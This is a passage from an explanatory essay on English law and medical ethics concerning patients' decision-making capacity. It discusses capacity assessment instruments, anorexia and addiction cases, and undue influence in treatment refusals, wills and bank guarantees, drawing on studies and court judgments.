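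Marson and colleagues concluded that knowing the legal standards can make doctors more consistent. That is plausible, but the two studies are not directly comparable because the second used different patients. Of those 21 patients, 11 had moderate rather than mild disease, so some may have been easier to judge. Even when given the standards, two of these doctors would have disagreed about roughly one patient in four.

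The most encouraging results come from the Maudsley, a psychiatric hospital in London. Two researchers separately interviewed the same 55 newly admitted patients, usually a few days apart, using both the MacCAT-T and an ordinary clinical interview. They reached the same verdict on 91% of patients, with a kappa of 0.82. This was a harder test than scoring one recording twice, because patients' condition could change between interviews and each researcher could follow up answers differently. The researchers also simply asked ward staff for a verdict, and agreement with them was lower, with a kappa of 0.51.

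The researchers also asked four senior clinicians to judge the patients from transcripts. The average kappa was about 0.6 when the clinicians had only the transcripts. It rose above 0.8 for a second set of transcripts, which came with a short summary of each patient's history, reason for admission and risk of harm. The summaries may have helped the clinicians interpret ambiguous answers, or the clinicians may have improved with practice. The summaries may also have given them all the same reason for alarm. A patient's risk of harming himself does not show whether he can understand what his medication does, but it could easily lead four clinicians to agree that he should not be allowed to refuse it.

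When the clinicians met to discuss the cases they had disagreed on, they found that they differed on how consistent a patient needs to be. Some thought a stretch of sensible reasoning, or a brief recognition of being ill, was enough to show capacity, while others thought anything more than a trivial inconsistency showed a lack of it. The clinicians also suspected that they had been more lenient with patients who agreed to treatment. After the discussion, they still could not agree unanimously on two of the patients.

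### Why some abilities are harder to measure

Different instruments can also give different results for the same patient. Before designing the ACCT, Moye and colleagues compared three instruments in 88 older adults with dementia: the MacCAT-T, one from Marson's group and one from the psychologist Barry Edelstein. They found good evidence that the instruments measured understanding, but mixed evidence for the other abilities. According to *Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity in Older Adults* (2007), a review of the field, agreement between the instruments was good for understanding, fair for reasoning and expressing a choice, and poor for appreciation.

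The questions about appreciation help to explain why. Assessors using the MacCAT-T ask whether the patient has any reason to doubt the diagnosis or the possible benefit of treatment. Those using Marson's instrument ask what she would need to do to plan for the treatment and how it would probably turn out, and those using Edelstein's ask why the doctor is recommending it.

The ACCT therefore has separate scales for distrust of the doctor and for trouble picturing the future. In the pilot study, both patient groups had more trouble picturing the future than the healthy group, but only the patients with schizophrenia scored worse on the distrust scale.

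Understanding is easier to measure, but the usual method also tests memory, because the patient has to repeat what the doctor has just told her. With the ACCT, she can look at a written list while she answers, which fits the English duty to help a person decide. At the Maudsley, some patients found the amount of information in the MacCAT-T overwhelming, and others who clearly had capacity found it demeaning to repeat things back.

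Which ability matters most also depends on the kind of patient. Researchers in London compared 164 psychiatric patients at the Maudsley with 125 medical patients at the general hospital next door, all of whom could state a clear choice. A psychiatrist had interviewed each patient using the MacCAT-T and then judged their capacity under the English legal test. In both hospitals, the great majority of patients with poor understanding lacked capacity. Among those with good understanding, 39% of the psychiatric patients lacked capacity, compared with 13% of the medical patients.

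The table covers only the patients with good understanding. "Poor" means half marks or less.

| Patients | Number | Poor appreciation | Poor reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric, without capacity | 48 | 45 | 8 |
| Psychiatric, with capacity | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Medical, without capacity | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Medical, with capacity | 82 | 2 | 25 |

In the psychiatric hospital, where most patients had psychosis or a severe mood disorder, appreciation scores separated patients with capacity from those without it very well. In the general hospital, where cognitive impairment was common, reasoning was the better guide. All 12 of the medical patients without capacity had poor reasoning scores, but so did 25 of those with capacity. If doctors had counted half marks or less on reasoning as a fail, two-thirds of the patients who failed would have been people the psychiatrist considered able to decide.

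The figures are also somewhat circular, because the psychiatrist who gave the scores used them to help reach the verdict. They are still useful for deciding what to examine. If Margaret's doctor suspects early dementia, the doctor should continue after she has repeated the facts correctly and spend more time on how she compares the options.

### Where to set the threshold

Researchers who want a yes-or-no result from an instrument have to choose a threshold themselves. They can test healthy people and fail any patient who scores far below them. For the ACCT, Moye and colleagues counted a patient as lacking capacity if her score for understanding, appreciation or reasoning was two standard deviations below the healthy average. Researchers can also have experts judge a group of patients, then choose the cutoff scores that best reproduce the experts' verdicts.

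Kim, Caine and colleagues (2001), in *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, used both methods to assess whether the same people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease could consent to research. 84% of the patients failed when they were compared with healthy people, and 62% failed when the thresholds were based on the judgment of three experts. The choice of method therefore determined whether about one patient in five was judged able to consent.

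Neither method is clearly correct. A patient can do much worse than most people and still do well enough to make the decision, so comparing patients with healthy people does not answer the legal question. Experts' verdicts address that question more directly, but the studies of doctors watching the same films show how far experts can disagree. There is no independent test, like a biopsy for a tumour, to settle who is right.

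Assessors may also test the same patient on different facts, because the doctor writes the MacCAT-T's explanation for each patient. Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh (2025), in *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR*, tried to solve this for one group of Alzheimer's drugs. They asked 21 experts, in two rounds, what a patient needs to know about the drugs. The experts reached consensus on 85% of the features, 90% of the benefits and 88% of the risks.

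Standard wording will help few patients while so few doctors use the instruments. According to Karneboge and colleagues, only 4% of psychiatrists use tools like the MacCAT-T. *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* (2026) still describes the assessment as a matter for the treating physician, and notes that physicians may differ widely in what they count as capacity. Researchers are also testing whether other professionals can assess capacity. *Project DECIDE II* (2025), a trial of support for people with dementia who are planning their future care, is intended to compare the capacity judgments of dementia care managers with those of physicians and psychotherapists.

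For Margaret, the main benefit of a MacCAT-T interview would be the written record. The doctor would have to ask about all four abilities and note her answers, which a colleague or a judge could then read and dispute. If she lost points because she could not say what would happen in the week after stopping dialysis, somebody could explain it again and ask her the next morning. But the scoring sheet does not set how good her answers must be before she may refuse treatment that keeps her alive, so the doctor has to judge that and give reasons.

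## When illness or addiction may have shaped the choice

A patient can do well on every part of the MacCAT-T and still worry the doctor who scores it. Suppose she understands that she is starving, accepts that she may die, compares her options sensibly, and refuses food because being thin matters more to her than staying alive. Nobody else is pressuring her, so if anything is compelling her, it is her own illness. The doctor may miss this because the interview covers how she gets from her values to a decision, not how she came to have those values.

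### Anorexia and "pathological values"

The psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and her colleagues interviewed ten young women with anorexia nervosa about the illness, why they had lost so much weight, how they felt about treatment and when they might refuse it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the women scored about as well as healthy people on the MacCAT-T, and all or nearly all of them had capacity by the usual criteria.

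Yet most of them clearly intended to keep losing weight. They told the interviewers that thinness mattered more than family, friends, education, work or even life. One said, "Although I didn't mind dying, I really didn't want to", and explained that losing weight was the main thing.

Ten interviews can show that some patients have both good scores and such values, but not how common this is. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a larger study, by Elzakkers and colleagues, of 70 women who had been ill for more than eight years on average. Clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. The MacCAT-T gave a similar split, 43 to 25. So the MacCAT-T does detect problems in many patients with anorexia, though similar totals do not prove that it identified the same women as the clinicians.

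Tan and her colleagues proposed that assessors should treat some values as "pathological" because the patient's disorder produced them. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood also puts something above her own life, but that value comes from her faith. The distinction can matter within a single case. *Faith, ethics and Section 63 of the Mental Health Act 1983* describes RC, a Jehovah's Witness and detained psychiatric patient who had lost blood by cutting himself, and whose refusal of blood a judge upheld. His disorder might explain why he cut himself without explaining why he refused blood.

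Many psychiatrists share the intuition behind the proposal. In the survey reported in *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72% agreed that a refusal of treatment comes from the anorexia and does not fully reflect the patient's true wishes. Fewer, 56%, agreed that the illness compromises an adolescent's competence to decide about treatment.

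One objection is that the proposal is circular. Psychiatrists define anorexia partly by an intense desire to be thin, so saying that anorexia causes the desire amounts to saying that the desire causes itself. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports a similar complaint that capacity assessors presume a patient lacks capacity because she has anorexia, and then disregard her reasons.

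Even if the illness caused the value, somebody would still have to explain why that makes the patient worse at deciding. A man who nearly dies of a heart attack may come to care more about his children than his career, and nobody thinks he has lost capacity.

The proposal could also rule out any refusal of treatment by patients with anorexia. If valuing thinness is enough for incapacity, and every patient with anorexia values thinness, then none of them can ever refuse. A member of the public who watched a hearing about a woman called Pam had this worry because Pam had argued her case so eloquently. *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (Open Justice Court of Protection, 2024) replies that the illness intrudes on a patient's thinking about food and weight but leaves her thinking about other matters, such as money, relatively intact. This would limit the incapacity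 to decisions about food and weight, but those are the decisions she wants to make.

Some of Tan's co-authors, led by the ethicist Tony Hope, later gave a different account of what goes wrong. A patient may know that she is dangerously thin and still feel fat, just as a stick half in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. That feeling may drive her choice. When her doctor asks her to justify refusing food, the only logical answer she can give is that she would rather risk death than gain weight. Hope and his colleagues suspect that she may construct this preference on the spot to satisfy the doctor, who would then be recording a feeling as a value.

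Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, try to avoid judging the patient's values at all. They ask whether the patient can have values, gain access to them, reason with them, and act on the result. A severely depressed patient who does not care what happens to him may lack the first ability. A patient with a terror of needles may lose access to her wish to be treated. One patient with anorexia described being unable to act on her decision to eat. She longed for some melon her mother had brought to the hospital, but her hands shook and she "just couldn't do it".

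This helps with the circularity, because the doctor can point to a conflict between what the patient has decided and what she can do, not just to the desire that defines the illness. It also protects unusual values. Harcarik and colleagues discuss a person who wants surgeons to amputate a healthy leg because it feels alien to him. He compares a life of distress with a life without the leg and chooses the amputation, so on their account his ability to value seems intact, whatever the doctor thinks of the choice. They would find incapacity only if that ability were substantially impaired and some dysfunction of the mind or brain explained the impairment.

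But the patient who wholeheartedly prefers thinness to life would seem to pass too, and she was the reason for talking about pathological values. Paul Appelbaum also argues that anyone who adds a criterion should first show that it catches impaired patients, spares unimpaired ones and leads different assessors to the same answer. Harcarik and colleagues accept that they have no such data. Doctors already disagree a good deal about appreciation, and they are unlikely to agree more easily about whether a patient has access to her values.

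### How judges have decided

*Taking capacity seriously?* (Ruck Keene, Kane and colleagues, 2019) examined 40 published capacity disputes from the Court of Protection's first ten years. Judges found that the person had capacity in 13 cases and lacked it in 22, and gave a mixed answer in five. Where they found incapacity and named the missing ability, it was nearly always the ability to use or weigh information. Disputes about illness and values usually concern this part of the test.

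E was a 32-year-old former medical student with severe anorexia who had taken in no calories for about two months. Her parents and doctors had agreed that she should die in comfort. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *A Local Authority v E & Others* (2012), Mr Justice Peter Jackson accepted that she could understand and remember the facts and communicate her decision. But he found that she could not weigh the facts, because her need to avoid calories had become "the card that trumps all others". Heavy sedation and physical weakness had impaired her further.

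Jackson decided that doctors should feed E, by force if necessary, although she had only a 20% chance of recovery. The court-appointed expert had told him, "E does not want to eat. I don't think she wants to die." *Anorexia, Capacity, and Best Interests* compares E's case with two later ones and notes that the courts found all three women lacked capacity. One judge referred to a patient's "inappropriate indifference to matters of life and death", which comes close to faulting her for how little she valued her life.

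A recent judgment resembles *Re E*. UK Human Rights Blog's *Court of Protection* (2025) describes Patricia, who has anorexia, autism and pathological demand avoidance, a pattern of extreme resistance to everyday demands. Judges had respected her wishes about treatment in 2023. By 2025 she was much closer to death, and Mrs Justice Arbuthnot found that she lacked capacity to decide about treatment for her anorexia. The gap between Patricia's aims and her conduct seems to have counted most. She did not want to die, and she hoped to walk again and travel, but she refused the calories she needed for any of this.

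Under the Mental Health Act 1983, doctors can treat a detained patient's mental disorder even if she has the capacity to refuse, and English courts have accepted tube feeding as treatment for anorexia.

SB, a woman with bipolar disorder, won her case. She was 37, had a degree and had worked in IT. She became pregnant intentionally in December 2012 and attended her scans. Then she stopped taking her medication, and in April 2013 she began trying to get an abortion. By the hearing, she was in her 23rd week and doctors had detained her in hospital. Two psychiatrists thought she lacked capacity, and her own was "100% clear" about it. They believed her illness had made her paranoid about her husband and mother, and that this explained her change of mind.

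In the Court of Protection case *SB (A Patient; Capacity To Consent To Termination), Re* (2013), Mr Justice Holman accepted the woman's diagnosis but not the conclusion that she lacked capacity. He assumed that illness had distorted her view of her family, rather than hold something like a divorce hearing to find out whether her husband really was cold and unsupportive. He then looked at her other reasons. She was miserable in detention, worried about bringing up a child, did not want to give birth only to have the baby adopted, and felt suicidal at the thought of continuing the pregnancy.

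SB gave evidence herself, and Holman said that this had greatly helped him. She had kept to her decision for weeks and defended it under questioning. Holman also noticed a paradox in her psychiatrist's evidence. The psychiatrist would have been readier to find her capable if she had simply said that she did not want the baby, without giving reasons that he could find irrational.

The case closest to Margaret's is C's. She was about 50 and wanted to stop dialysis. After breast cancer, the end of a relationship and the loss of her home and business, she had taken 60 paracetamol tablets, which damaged her liver and kidneys. One of her doctors put the chance that her kidneys would recover at 85 to 95%, though it was falling with time. Two psychiatrists thought she could not weigh this prognosis, because she kept insisting that she would never get better and could not imagine recovering. They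 tentatively attributed this to a personality disorder.

MacDonald (2015), in *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V*, found that C had capacity to refuse dialysis. He saw from the hospital notes that her doctors had been less consistently optimistic than the psychiatrists supposed. On 2 November, for example, a doctor told her that nobody could predict how long her recovery would take or how complete it would be. She refused dialysis the next day, and a psychiatrist treated her pessimism as a sign of rigid thinking. On other occasions she plainly accepted that she might recover. When asked whether she would still refuse if she knew she would get better, she said yes.

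Her daughters' evidence also mattered. They described a woman who had always lived for her looks, men, money and a life that "sparkled", and who had said for years that she would not let herself grow old. They believed she had considered recovery and did not want the life it would give her. MacDonald concluded that she had considered the prognosis and given it no weight, which she was entitled to do. He added that he would have struggled to blame the disorder anyway, because a stubborn and self-centred person could have behaved the same way. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *A capacity masterclass from MacDonald J* treats his summary of the law as authoritative and notes that he updated it in 2023.

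C's case shows how the idea of pathological values could count against an unusual person. One psychiatrist diagnosed her with histrionic personality disorder, which doctors recognise partly by an excessive concern with physical attractiveness. An assessor could therefore have classed her lifelong love of beauty and parties as a symptom and disregarded it, even though it showed that the refusal was her own.

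Holman and MacDonald similarly set aside the beliefs that illness might have distorted and asked, in effect, whether enough was left to support the decision. There was enough for SB and C, but there seems to have been very little for Patricia, because everything else she wanted gave her a reason to eat.

E's case is harder to classify. She saw her life as pointless, and she had told a doctor that being fed against her will felt like reliving her childhood abuse about four times an hour. Neither reason for refusing depends on a fear of gaining weight. Jackson weighed her distress when he decided what was best for her, but a judge using Holman's approach might have given it more weight earlier, when deciding whether the choice was hers to make. But E was heavily sedated and extremely weak, whereas SB was well enough to argue her case in court.

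### Can someone addicted to heroin consent to receiving it?

Judges sometimes describe anorexia as an addiction. *Problems of Control* quotes a judgment in the case of a 16-year-old girl that calls anorexia an "addictive illness" that creates "a compulsion to refuse treatment". In several countries, doctors prescribe heroin to people who have not done well on other treatments. They need the patient's consent first, and here the worry is that compulsion may lead the patient to say yes.

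The philosopher Louis Charland argued in 2002 that this consent is doubtful. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Consent counts only if the person is able to refuse as well as accept.
2. Addiction to heroin is a compulsion to seek and use it, so an addicted person has lost control over that choice.
3. A doctor who offers heroin is offering the very thing she is compelled to seek, so she is almost certain to say yes.
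4. Addiction has also changed what she values, so weighing up the offer does not restore her control.
5. Her yes is therefore not enough to show that she has consented.

The argument gives no reason to doubt her consent to an appendix operation or her ability to manage her money in general.

The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu replied in 2006, mainly by disputing the second premise. They argue that a desire takes away a person's autonomy only if it is irresistible, and that the desire for heroin is not. They see it as a strong appetite of the same general kind as other desires for pleasure. They also point out that people are likely to be sober when they approach researchers about a trial. And choosing heroin despite its harms does not show that a person is thinking irrationally, since people without addictions also knowingly choose harmful pleasures.

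A small trial in Geneva, reported by Thomas Perneger and colleagues in 1998, bears on the third premise. They assigned 27 people to receive heroin at once and 24 to spend six months in other treatment, usually methadone, before they could have it. After the six months, only nine of the 24 took the heroin. If addiction made people almost certain to accept heroin, nearly all of them would have taken it.

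That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that people addicted to heroin cannot refuse it, but it does not refute Charland completely. Methadone had probably weakened the cravings of many in the waiting group by then, and everybody in the trial had agreed to join it. The result also suggests a practical safeguard. A doctor can ask for consent when the patient is neither intoxicated nor in withdrawal, and ask again after a period on another treatment.

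Harcarik and colleagues also think most people with addictions have the capacity to make their own decisions. They see an impairment in someone who resolves not to use drugs and then gives in to the impulse, but they think it is usually too slight to remove that capacity. On that view, the consent a person gives in a clinic after thinking it over is better evidence of what she wants than what she does when a dealer calls.

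### Four signs that a value is the person's own

Assessors can rarely prove where a value came from, but they can look for signs that it belongs to the patient. The easiest sign to check is stability over time. C said in September that she would not want to live if she needed dialysis for good, and she was still saying it in November. Margaret's doctor could ask her again next week.

But an illness can be very stable. A 28-year-old woman known as W had had an eating disorder for 20 years and had spent about ten of them in hospital, according to Mental Health Law Online's *Re W (Medical Treatment)* (2016). If stability were enough to make a choice authentic, her refusal to eat would qualify. Even a long illness can end, though. Slides from Doughty Street Chambers cite a study in which about half of the patients who were still ill with anorexia after nine years had recovered by 22 years.

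A choice's fit with the person's earlier commitments is often more informative, and it strongly supported C's case. The psychiatrist Scott Kim suggests asking whether the patient is acting out of character and, if so, whether the new values appeared with an illness. He gives the example of a depressed person who stopped taking medication three weeks ago and began wanting to die soon afterwards. Kim would not treat this as enough to show incapacity, and SB's case suggests he is right to be careful. SB also changed her mind soon after stopping her medication, but she still had good reasons for doing so.

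A sincere convert fails this test. Suppose a lifelong atheist becomes a Jehovah's Witness at 60, after a frightening stay in hospital, and then refuses a transfusion. His refusal follows an illness and conflicts with nearly everything he believed before, but it may express his deepest belief now. In W's case, the test has no earlier adult commitments to compare with her refusal, because she fell ill at about eight.

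A third possibility is to find out what the patient endorses when she is well. Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010) interviewed 29 young women for *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* and noted that patients can later change their minds about compulsion. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* lists "retrospective gratitude" among the themes in articles on treating adolescents against their will. Gratitude is some evidence that refusing treatment was not the patient's own choice. But patients who died cannot be asked, those who are still angry may avoid researchers, and treatment itself may have changed what grateful patients value.

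The answer also tends to come too late, unless the patient gives it in advance. E tried to do so in a document she signed in October 2011, refusing tube feeding and stating that nobody should take any later behaviour to the contrary as a change of mind. Jackson did not accept it, because nobody had fully assessed her capacity at the time and doctors had detained her under the Mental Health Act that same day. Somebody like W, who has been ill since childhood, may have no healthy adult self to consult, and an assessor who insisted on that self's endorsement could never accept anything she wanted.

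Finally, an assessor can ask for reasons. SB and C both had several, which probably decided their cases. But fluent reasons can mislead, as Pam's eloquence and the MacCAT-T scores of Tan's ten patients show. If Hope and his colleagues are right, some patients come up with their reasons because a doctor asks for them.

Asking people for reasons can also miss real values. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease still value things after they have lost the ability to make their own treatment decisions. A man may still sincerely hate being away from his garden when he can no longer explain why.

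If Margaret's doctor suspected that depression lay behind her wish to stop dialysis, the doctor could usefully adapt the question C was asked, and ask Margaret whether she would still want to stop if her mood lifted. Margaret may not be able to tell. But if she agrees to stay on dialysis for a few weeks while the doctor treats the depression, the doctor can ask her again when she is better.

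## Testing whether another person overbore the will

Suppose Margaret is not depressed and can explain what she is doing, but asks her bank to give Paul her savings because he has worn her down. A capacity assessment would miss this pressure. English judges deal with it through the doctrine of undue influence. Margaret's daughter could ask a judge to set the gift aside by proving that Paul overbore her mother's will. Or she could prove certain facts about the relationship and the gift, and Paul would then have to show that Margaret chose freely.

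### Proving the pressure directly

The usual test comes from *Hall v Hall* (1868), in which Sir J. P. Wilde told a jury deciding whether a will was valid that "a testator may be led but not driven". Lord Justice Newey quotes Wilde's direction in the Court of Appeal's *Rita Rea v Remo Rea & Ors* (2024). The test allows a lot of persuasion. Someone who hopes to inherit may appeal to the testator's affection, remind her of what he has done for her, or play on her pity. But he may not press her so hard that she gives in without being convinced. Threats can amount to such pressure, and so can nagging that she yields to for the sake of peace, even if nobody uses force.

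The judge therefore has to find out whether she came to agree. Suppose Paul tells Margaret every evening that her daughter has a good job and he has nothing. If Margaret comes to think that he needs the money more, a will in his favour stands, however persistent he has been. If she still thinks her daughter should have it and signs only to get some sleep, the will fails. In *Wingrove v Wingrove*, another Victorian case, Sir James Hannen said that a coerced testator who could speak her mind would say, "this is not my wish, but I must do it". He added that a will is still valid if disreputable arguments persuaded her.

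Lies are a problem for this test, because a person who believes a lie has been convinced. Judges treat some of these cases as fraudulent calumny, a kind of fraud in which someone uses a false accusation to turn a testator against a person who might otherwise inherit. If Paul hid the daughter's letters and told Margaret that her family had forgotten her, a judge could reject the will on this ground. But Paul must have known that the accusation was false or not cared whether it was true. If the letters had gone astray and he believed what he said, his mistake would not be enough to invalidate the will.

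How much pressure is too much depends on the person. Craigie quotes Mr Justice Lewison's remark in *Edwards*, a more recent case about a will, that it is easier to overbear a weak and ill person than "a hale and hearty one". Just talking to someone very feeble may tire her enough that she will agree to anything for the sake of quiet. An hour's conversation that could be ordinary persuasion for a healthy woman of 50 could be undue influence for Margaret after dialysis.

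This is sensible, but Craigie points out that an assessor might treat a person's disability as proof that somebody overbore her will, instead of examining whether anybody did. Hannen's judgment contains a partial safeguard. Margaret's daughter must prove that Paul used his power to overbear Margaret and that this produced the will, not just that he had the power.

### *Re T* and *Mrs U*

In *Re T* (1992), the Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to a refusal of medical treatment. T, who was 20 and 34 weeks pregnant, was in hospital with pneumonia a few days after a road accident. She was in severe pain and taking pethidine, a narcotic painkiller. On the Sunday afternoon, her mother, a Jehovah's Witness, spent time alone with her. At 5 pm, T told a nurse she did not want a blood transfusion, although nobody had suggested one.

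That night, T's mother was alone with her again in the ambulance to the maternity unit. Soon afterwards, T repeated her refusal and asked whether the doctors could use something else, such as sugar solutions. A doctor told her that there were other fluids, though they carried oxygen less well, and that transfusions were not often necessary after a Caesarean. She then signed a refusal form that nobody had read or explained to her. Her baby was stillborn, and she was soon on a ventilator.

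Mr Justice Ward thought T was capable of deciding and had not been unduly influenced, but he allowed the transfusion because he believed she had not meant her refusal to apply if her life was at risk. Her father had testified that she would take blood rather than die. The Court of Appeal upheld the result, but Lord Donaldson and Lady Justice Butler-Sloss thought T's mother had unduly influenced her.

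Donaldson also advised doctors to ask, "does the patient really mean what he says", or is he saying it for a quiet life, to satisfy someone else, or because he can no longer think for himself? Even very strong persuasion is acceptable if the patient still decides independently. Doctors should consider the persuader's relationship to the patient and the strength of the patient's will, which pain, tiredness and depression all weaken. A religious argument from a close relative should alert them to possible undue influence, but does not prove it.

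The evidence in T's case was circumstantial. T was never able to say what her mother had told her, and her mother chose not to give evidence. The judges relied on T's condition, her mother's convictions and the timing of T's two refusals, which both came unexpectedly after she had been alone with her mother. This evidence is persuasive, but T had told the nurse that she still held some of the beliefs she grew up with, and a frightened young woman might return to them without anyone pressuring her.

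Lord Justice Staughton agreed that the refusal was invalid, but he thought it misleading to ask whether a patient acted voluntarily or of her own free will. Every decision is voluntary unless somebody compels it, he reasoned, and every decision results from some influence, including the surgeon's advice. To invalidate a refusal, the influence must make the patient depart from her own wishes "to an extent that the law regards as undue". He admitted that he could not be more precise, and the test is circular. English judges have generally avoided defining undue influence, whereas California defines it by statute.

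The hospital's lawyers had argued that once doctors found a patient to be of sound mind, they had no duty to question a signed refusal. The Independent reported Donaldson's reply that a few questions might have shown that T was not a Jehovah's Witness and that her mother might have influenced her. Another Independent report included the complaint that the ruling would give doctors "an investigative rather than a caring role". But a doctor could have done a lot for T without investigating anybody, by talking to her without her mother present and explaining that she might die without blood.

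Craigie contrasts T's case with that of *Mrs U*. Mr U had signed a form allowing his wife to use his frozen sperm if he died. The fertility clinic had ethical concerns and asked him to withdraw his consent, so he altered the form. He died suddenly soon afterwards. Mrs U argued that the clinic had put him under undue influence, but the court found that he had still been thinking and deciding for himself. On appeal, she argued that this test was too strict, and lost again.

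Mr U had arguably altered the form to satisfy somebody else, which is one of the warning signs in Donaldson's guidance. His case suggests that going along with a request is not enough to show undue influence if the person could have refused. The judges also had more reason to be cautious than in *Re T*, because doctors can justify a life-saving transfusion without a valid decision from the patient, but, as Lady Hale pointed out, only consent could justify continuing to store the sperm. The Court of Appeal said that courts should be slow to find undue influence where consent matters so much.

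### Presuming undue influence

For gifts and contracts made during a person's lifetime, her family may not need to prove what happened in private. The leading case is *Etridge*, decided in 2001 by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. A judge presumes undue influence if one person had a position of influence over the other and friendship, family ties or charity would not easily explain the transaction.

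Judges automatically treat some relationships as giving one person influence over the other, including parent and child, doctor and patient, and spiritual adviser and follower. Craigie's list does not include paid carers, so Margaret's daughter would probably need evidence that her mother trusted Paul or depended on him. Paul's two years of living in Margaret's house and looking after her would be strong evidence. The daughter would also have to show that the gift needs explaining, which a gift of all Margaret's savings does, unlike a Christmas present to a carer.

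Lord Justice Lindley gave the reason for this approach in *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), which *Re T* quotes. Judges had set gifts aside without proof that anyone had used his influence, to protect people in "circumstances which render proof of it impossible". The presumption therefore determines who loses when nobody can find out whether Paul used his influence over Margaret, but it does not establish that he did.

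Paul's usual answer would be that Margaret had independent legal advice. If a solicitor saw her alone and warned her that she would have nothing left, and she still wanted to go ahead, a judge might well let the gift stand. But the advice may be weaker evidence that she chose freely than it seems. According to a summary of *Etridge* in Estates Gazette, a solicitor must normally try to make sure that the client understands the transaction and its effect, but need not check for undue influence or decide whether the transaction is sensible unless the solicitor knows something unusual about the case.

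A frightened client can understand everything her solicitor tells her and sign anyway. Legal advice therefore protects better against confusion than against pressure, although a private meeting gives Margaret a chance to say she is afraid of Paul.

### When a bank must take precautions

*Etridge* was about bank loans. In a typical case, a man wants to borrow money for his business and his wife offers her share of their home as security. If he pressured her into it, she can have the transaction set aside as against him. But the lender holds the charge over her home and may have acted in good faith.

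The judges' solution was to make lenders take precautions whenever someone guarantees another person's debts and the relationship between them is not a commercial one. CMS's *Etridge*, a law firm's summary from 2001, notes that this applies to husbands as well as wives, and even to a wife who is a director of the company whose debts she is guaranteeing. The bank does not have to investigate the marriage. The steps, as the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025) summarises them, are roughly these:

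1. The bank writes directly to the wife. It tells her that a solicitor acting for her must confirm in writing that she has had a full explanation, and that after signing she will not be able to dispute that the transaction binds her.
2. It asks her to choose a solicitor to advise her separately from her husband. She may use his solicitor, but the bank must ask whether she would prefer a different one.
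3. It provides information about her husband's finances. If he will not allow this, the transaction cannot go ahead.
4. If it suspects that he has misled her or that she is not acting freely, it tells her solicitor why.
5. It waits for her reply and for the solicitor's confirmation before it proceeds.

In the second step, the wife should meet the solicitor without her husband in the room. A bank that follows the procedure can normally enforce the loan even if the husband is later found to have pressured her. A bank that doesn't follow it may lose its security if she proves undue influence. The judges accepted that some wives would still sign under pressure, but wanted to reduce that risk without making ordinary borrowing much more expensive.

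*Waller-Edwards* concerned when a bank must take these steps. Catherine Waller-Edwards owned a mortgage-free house worth about £600,000 and had £150,000 in savings. In late 2011, when she was emotionally vulnerable, she began a relationship with Nicholas Bishop, a builder. He persuaded her to exchange her house and savings for a property he was building. In 2013 they remortgaged it together, with the same solicitor acting for both of them and for the bank.

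The bank knew that £39,500 of the loan, about a tenth of it, would pay off Bishop's car loan and credit card, but not that £142,000 would go to his former wife. After the couple separated, Waller-Edwards could not keep up the payments, and the bank tried to take possession of the house. The trial judge found that Bishop had unduly influenced her throughout. But he and two appeal courts held that the bank had not needed to take precautions, because the loan as a whole was for the couple's joint purposes.

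The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lady Simler held that a bank must follow the procedure whenever it can see that more than a trivial part of a couple's loan will pay off the debts of only one of them. The lower courts had asked whether Waller-Edwards might have benefited from the car or the credit card. Simler thought this was the wrong question, because Waller-Edwards had taken on liability for her partner's debts and received nothing in return.

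The bank's lawyers argued that the risk of pressure varies from one loan to another, so judges should look at the whole transaction. Simler accepted that the risk varies, but pointed out that a bank either has to follow the procedure or doesn't have to do anything. Its staff also need a rule they can apply from the paperwork.

This will send many couples to a solicitor when neither partner is under any pressure. That seems reasonable when the alternative is to have bank staff guess which borrowers are being bullied. According to a report published by the Financial Conduct Authority, which Simler also cited, up to one in six UK women have suffered financial abuse from a partner or former partner. The rule does not let a bank ignore other warning signs it notices. But the rule covers only what the bank can see, and in this case most of the money that went to Bishop's own purposes was hidden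 from the bank.

### Why wills are harder to challenge

Judges do not presume undue influence in disputes over wills, so anyone who alleges it has to prove that somebody coerced the testator. Wilde, by then Lord Penzance, explained why in *Parfitt v Lawless*. Parents, spouses and lawyers may use their natural influence to obtain a legacy, as long as the testator understands what she is doing and remains a free agent. People usually leave their property to those they are closest to, so a rule that treated closeness and a large legacy as suspicious would cast doubt on many ordinary wills.

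*Rea v Rea* shows how hard this kind of coercion is to prove. Anna Rea died in 2016, aged 85. Her daughter Rita had lived with her and cared for her since Anna's heart attack in 2009. An old will divided everything equally between Rita and her three brothers. In December 2015, Anna made a new will that left Rita the house, Anna's only substantial asset. After a trial, two appeals and a retrial, Judge Hodge found that Rita had coerced Anna. Some of his reasons are below, with the innocent explanations that Lord Justice Newey suggested when the case returned to the Court of Appeal.

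| What the trial judge relied on | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Anna was frail and depended on Rita | She was grateful for six years of care |
| She insisted on having Rita at her first meeting with the solicitor | She wanted Rita to know that she was recognising that care |
| She changed her will days after two of her sons stopped helping | She felt that they had abandoned her |
| Rita gave an untrue account of how the will came about | Rita did not want to admit that she had encouraged her mother |
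| Neither of them told the sons about the will | They were embarrassed or wanted to avoid a row |

Newey held that undue influence must be more probable than any other explanation, so a challenge fails if persuasion is just as likely. He also thought judges should often start by treating coercion as improbable, because people who hope to inherit are more likely to rely on affection, gratitude or persuasion. The Court of Appeal upheld the will.

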